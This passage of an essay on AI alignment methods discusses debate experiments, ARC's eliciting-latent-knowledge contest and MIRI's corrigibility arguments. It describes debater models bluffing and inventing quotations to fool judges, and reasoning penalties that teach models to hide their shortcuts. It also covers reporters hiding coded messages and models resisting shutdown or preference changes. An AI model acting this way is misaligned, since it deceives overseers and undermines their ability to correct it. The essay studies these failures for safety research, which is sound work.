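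In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words. They think that without limits like this, fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on beating Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge, although she also used bold type, capital letters and accusations.

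*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that similar tactics also affected human judges' decisions. The study used 68 dialogues about detective mysteries, written with the help of a language model, that contained manipulative rhetoric such as jargon, wordiness and overlooked fallacies. However, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively when they defend what they believe, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth.

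These experiments don't settle whether trained debaters would use obfuscated arguments. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues report finding any, but they weren't looking for them. Elasky and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among the assumptions of a larger safety case that they don't test. In the maths debates, the weaker model could also solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, so a judge or critic could often reject a false conclusion by working out the answer, without having to find the faulty step.

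The bluffs that Bob did learn are much easier to produce than a long argument with a hidden flaw. Training may not produce obfuscated arguments until judges stop falling for simpler tricks, so their absence from these transcripts is only weak evidence that it won't. A direct test would use questions that researchers can answer but the debaters can't. For example, researchers could multiply two large secret primes and have the models debate whether the product has a factor in a given range.

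### Penalties for bad behaviour

Limiting how Bob could argue worked reasonably well in the debate experiments. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that such penalties and restrictions are a poor foundation for safety. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers will respond to a penalty for deception by looking for a way to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its builders expect the search to fail. They compared the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to compete with the heating coil and stop the bread from burning.

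Ordinary training could also make a penalty on visible signs of bad behaviour backfire, without any deliberate search and even in a system that has no views about its programmers. Suppose developers check a model's written reasoning for shortcuts and penalise the model only when it writes about taking them. If shortcuts still earn reward, training favours those the model doesn't mention. The developers would then see fewer shortcuts in the reasoning even if the model took just as many.

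The debate trial by Kenton and colleagues partly fits this argument. The word limit stopped Bob from winning by length alone, but he still earned reward whenever the judge voted against Alice. He learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This rarely won him a majority of the judge's votes, so the limit worked with the standard judge.

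The trial can't show whether the limit pushed Bob towards quibbling, because he might have learned to quibble without it. It also didn't involve an agent capable of the kind of search that worried Soares and colleagues.

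## What stories, theorems and experiments can each show

The models in these trials are far weaker than the agents Soares and colleagues had in mind. Researchers can't test how a much more capable system would behave, and they disagree about which other kinds of evidence to trust.

### A builder and a breaker

Paul Christiano's method is to propose an algorithm and then look for a story in which it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a game. A builder proposes a way to train a system, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the training goes wrong. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the story contradicts itself. The breaker needs a new story if the builder succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new algorithm.

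The example is an AI that runs the machinery of a vault with a diamond in it. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a fake. To forecast the fake correctly, the predictor must in some sense hold information about the theft in its internal state. The builder therefore wants to train a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

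The first round goes like this:

1. The builder trains the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.
2. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net (a set of variables linked by probabilities) to understand the world, but not the same one.
3. The builder wants the reporter to translate between the two. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the reporter can look up where the diamond is.
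4. The breaker replies that the reporter could instead work out what a person would believe after watching the video, and give that as its answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people were right about all those cases. They differ only when a theft fools people. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the translator over the simulator, so the breaker wins.

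Next, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 misses the attack, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets a training question wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 gets the question right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

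In a later round, Christiano and colleagues assume that methods such as debate work perfectly and help people learn new science. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training AI assistants to explain it. The network could then still contain knowledge that people lack.

Christiano and colleagues can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study failures that would appear only in very capable models.

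Eliezer Yudkowsky gave another argument for concrete stories in a 2021 conversation, published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). He argued that vague plans hide contradictions. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, an advocate may imagine it supplying full instructions for building nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, the same advocate may imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. An advocate who had to describe one specific task would see that nobody could check the nanotechnology instructions.

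### How plausible a story has to be

The breaker's story only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a training method that works even if the predictor is a tidy Bayes net, though real predictors won't be. The breaker must also show that the reporter's answer is clearly false, and that the system understands the question and knows the right answer. A reporter that says "banana" throughout 2022 and is otherwise honest doesn't count as a counterexample, because ordinary training methods would probably rule it out.

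The story must also hold up as the breaker adds detail. Christiano rejected one of his own stories, in which an AI predicted events by simulating the world's physics in full detail, because this is impossible if the simulation has to include the computer running it. He then found a less extreme version that avoided the contradiction and still defeated the algorithm.

One reader suggested that a general worry, such as that designers can't fully control what a network learns, would defeat any proposal. Christiano replied that a story has to describe how something bad happens.

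The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, applied this standard to other people's ideas in early 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it got past every counterexample ARC had listed by then.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI, since true answers should be more useful than invented ones. The simplest versions earned only an honourable mention because the reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. Versions that blocked this won prizes. ARC could defeat those versions only by making the more pessimistic assumption that the reporter could hide a code in answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

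Another winner imagined a thief who takes one second to put a false picture in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. An honest reporter always answers that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates people gives the same answer until the picture goes up between two camera frames, and then its answer jumps to saying that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely alters the predictor but greatly changes the world it describes, so even an honest reporter's answers would jump.

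Other people proposed checking the AI against extra sensors it had not been told about. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC replies that the AI might use the designers' past actions to work out, with little computation, where the sensors are, and then predict what every sensor will show.

ARC had counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries. The problem is therefore hard by ARC's rules, but we can't infer from this how often real networks would mislead people in the ways the counterexamples describe. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations may never come up in practice. A training method that fails in one of these stories might still be the best one available.

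### Arguing from repeated failure

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI draws a broader conclusion from its own failures. If there were a natural design for an AI that lets people correct their mistakes, MIRI would expect to find a simple mathematical version of it in small models. Instead, each fix led to a new problem. MIRI takes this as a sign that corrigibility conflicts with planning itself, because an agent can use the same reasoning to get around its programmers' restrictions as it uses to get around other obstacles.

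MIRI also explains that a formula would be useful even though developers train AI systems on data. Developers who can't say exactly what corrigibility is will struggle to design a training set for it or to check that a system has learned it, just as someone who knows only a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, would struggle to do the same for addition.

According to the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints the argument, an earlier draft said that the intuitions MIRI gained from this work were the real reason it was strongly confident that the problem is hard.

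Critics doubt that the failures can support so much confidence. MIRI accepts that people have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. The 2015 paper considered only agents that maximise expected utility. One commenter on the post says that justifying MIRI's claim would take something like 20 such papers, each with weaker assumptions, along with impossibility theorems and ways around them. Others, including Holtman, think that existing ideas solve the small problem.

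Another reader noticed that MIRI's list of failed attempts left out myopic agents, which care only about the near future. Hudson later based the corrigibility transformation on an agent that cares only about its immediate reward. Rohin Shah points out that CIRL agents make plans and still accept many kinds of correction, at least for a while. This fairly challenges the idea that planning and accepting correction are incompatible, but Carey's example of a sign error shows that a CIRL agent may reject the correction that people need most.

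Repeated failure is stronger evidence that no solution exists when the attempts differ from each other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a simple corrigible design exists and that, if it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. After ten independent failures, the probability that it exists falls to 26%. If all ten attempts depended on the same idea, so that they would succeed or fail together, it falls only to 47%.

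Most of the repairs to utility indifference combined the same two utility functions in slightly different ways, so they are closer to the second case. Thornley's theorems are better evidence because they cover every agent that meets their conditions, but they don't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which might avoid the problem. MIRI's experience is therefore good evidence that a utility maximiser is hard to make corrigible, but much weaker evidence about other designs.

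### Ideal agents and trained networks

MIRI compares its utility maximisers to physics exercises in which a perfect sphere rolls down a perfectly smooth slope. Someone who can't solve the exercise will often have more trouble with a real slope, but real-world complications can also make a task easier. For example, people can walk on a pavement only because it has friction.

Christiano and colleagues defend their own simplified models more cautiously. They see no reason why a messy network would be easier to train to answer honestly, but they think the messiness might delay some failures. As a rough illustration, a method that works for a tidy Bayes net with up to a billion parameters might work for a real network with up to a trillion.

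Some commenters think utility theory describes real agents badly. One asks why evolution, which has optimised animals for so long, produced animals so unlike utility maximisers. Part of the answer is that computation uses resources, which the basic theory ignores. Another commenter compares MIRI's argument to using VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a model can fit, to predict that large neural networks would never work. These networks can fit so many patterns that we might expect them to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new data.

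*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that language models learn early in their development what people mean by honesty and harmlessness, so training can build on those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, had no way to point human motives directly at genetic fitness. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but the essay argues that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the model's motives.

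Nobody has a rule for when utility theory is accurate enough to use. Its defenders compare it to Newton's theory of gravity, which was useful despite its errors, but physicists know when Newton's theory is accurate enough.

A stronger reply is that training may push capable systems towards consistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up where it started, so a capable agent has a reason to change itself. In 2025, one defender argued that models didn't yet show long-term goals because they could handle only tasks that took people about two hours, while most such goals need months of planning. If so, models should resist correction more as they take on longer tasks. The models in the *ShutdownMod* tests rarely ignored a request they could verify. This is mild evidence against the prediction, but those tasks didn't require months of planning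 either.

The researcher Richard Ngo suggested a different kind of evidence to Yudkowsky: impressive predictions made in advance. Ngo wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's abstract idea of goal-directed reasoning was well enough defined to predict anything, and thought such predictions would help settle this. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking Newton to prove that calculus is a powerful piece of mathematics. He thought the important question was how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. That is the right question to ask about trained networks, but answering it means studying them, and Ngo's test would still help show whether the abstraction has any definite content.

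### What experiments can count against

MIRI does say it made one such prediction. In 2024, researchers found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes resisted changes to its preferences, which MIRI says well-informed people had expected since the 2000s. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replies that a follow-up study found similarly capable models that don't behave this way, and accuses MIRI of citing language models when they behave badly but calling them too stupid to count when they behave well.

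The experiment in which models resisted shutdown during maths problems led to a similar dispute. Neel Nanda concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. A member of Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, answered that confusion doesn't explain everything. Some models still resisted after receiving explicit instructions about what took priority, and they resisted more when the researchers moved those instructions from the user's prompt to the developer's.

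One commenter argues that we can't learn anything about what a model would do in a real situation from its behaviour in an obviously fake test. If so, bad behaviour in such tests isn't evidence for MIRI's view either.

More generally, MIRI worries that no safe test can reproduce the situation that matters, in which an AI has real power. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him first as mock dictator of your town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of how he would rule the country. Researchers could try to simulate real power for an AI, but they would need an accurate theory of how it thinks and how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable.

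*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that trial and error will quickly fix every problem researchers can detect, but leave the main ones. Max Harms is more hopeful, and thinks an agent whose only goal is corrigibility might become more corrigible over time, even if its first version is imperfect. There are also theoretical arguments that it would become less corrigible, and Harms says people basically have to test it and hope the result carries over to superintelligence. Because this is so risky, Harms would rather people didn't build superintelligence at all.

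Tests on current models can refute the claim that every capable model resists correction. They are much weaker evidence that a far more capable model would accept correction, especially if it could tell it had a real chance to take control.

### Proofs as lists of assumptions

A proof with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful, because critics can see which assumptions to attack. Carey could test the off-switch theorem by changing one assumption, and designers can go through the conditions of Thornley's theorems one at a time. A failure story is less helpful because it shows that a design fails in one world, but the designer has to work out which features of that world caused the failure.

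*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a principle from ARC's later work on predicting a neural network's behaviour from its weights. For any network architecture and any level of accuracy, some method of analysing the weights should work at least as well as sampling (running the network on many random inputs), on average over random weights. A critic could refute this claim by finding one architecture for which no such method exists. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one standard type of network more efficiently than sampling does.

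If similar methods worked for rare events, they would be useful for safety, because testers may need millions of random inputs to see a one-in-a-million failure once. However, the principle is about networks with random weights, not the trained networks that developers deploy.

Checking a theorem's assumptions also doesn't show whether its definitions are right. A critic who had checked only the assumptions of the utility-indifference theorem would have missed the coin and arm examples, which showed that its definition of manipulation was too narrow.

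### When theory and trials disagree

Carey's quantilizers did best in Hopper, where their guarantee did not apply. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for safety but doesn't show that they are necessary.

The theory of prover-estimator debate looks more promising than the results of Guan and Hou's early trial, but they can both be right because the proof doesn't show that training will find a suitable estimator. More theory about the ideal estimator won't show whether training can find one, so researchers need to train an estimator and measure how far it falls short of the ideal.

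Hudson's grid worlds didn't test the penalty for creating incorrigible agents, which depends on designers listing every action that would create one. More grid worlds would add little unless their agents could build other agents in ways the designers hadn't listed.

### AI systems as breakers

AI systems could also take over some of the search for counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues hoped their theoretical work would make it easier to delegate alignment research to AI systems under close supervision. Yudkowsky doubts this can be safe, because he thinks any system that does alignment research better than people would be dangerously powerful.

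Looking for counterexamples is one of the safer tasks to delegate, because people can often check the answer themselves. For example, a program could generate thousands of small worlds with a coin and a shutdown button, work out what a utility-indifferent agent would do in each, and list the cases where the agent prefers one of two actions that differ only in when the button is pressed. It would soon find the case with the arm, and a person could confirm the result with two lines of arithmetic, without trusting the program.

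Someone would first have to tell the program what to look for, though, and a search based on the 2015 theorem's definition of manipulation would have missed the arm. A language model might be more useful, because it could suggest actions that people would call manipulative even if the definition doesn't cover them.

The result is harder to interpret when an AI reports no counterexample. The AI may have searched in the wrong place, or it may have found a flaw and not reported it. In the second case, developers would need a way to get that information out of the model, which is the problem ARC posed in its contest.
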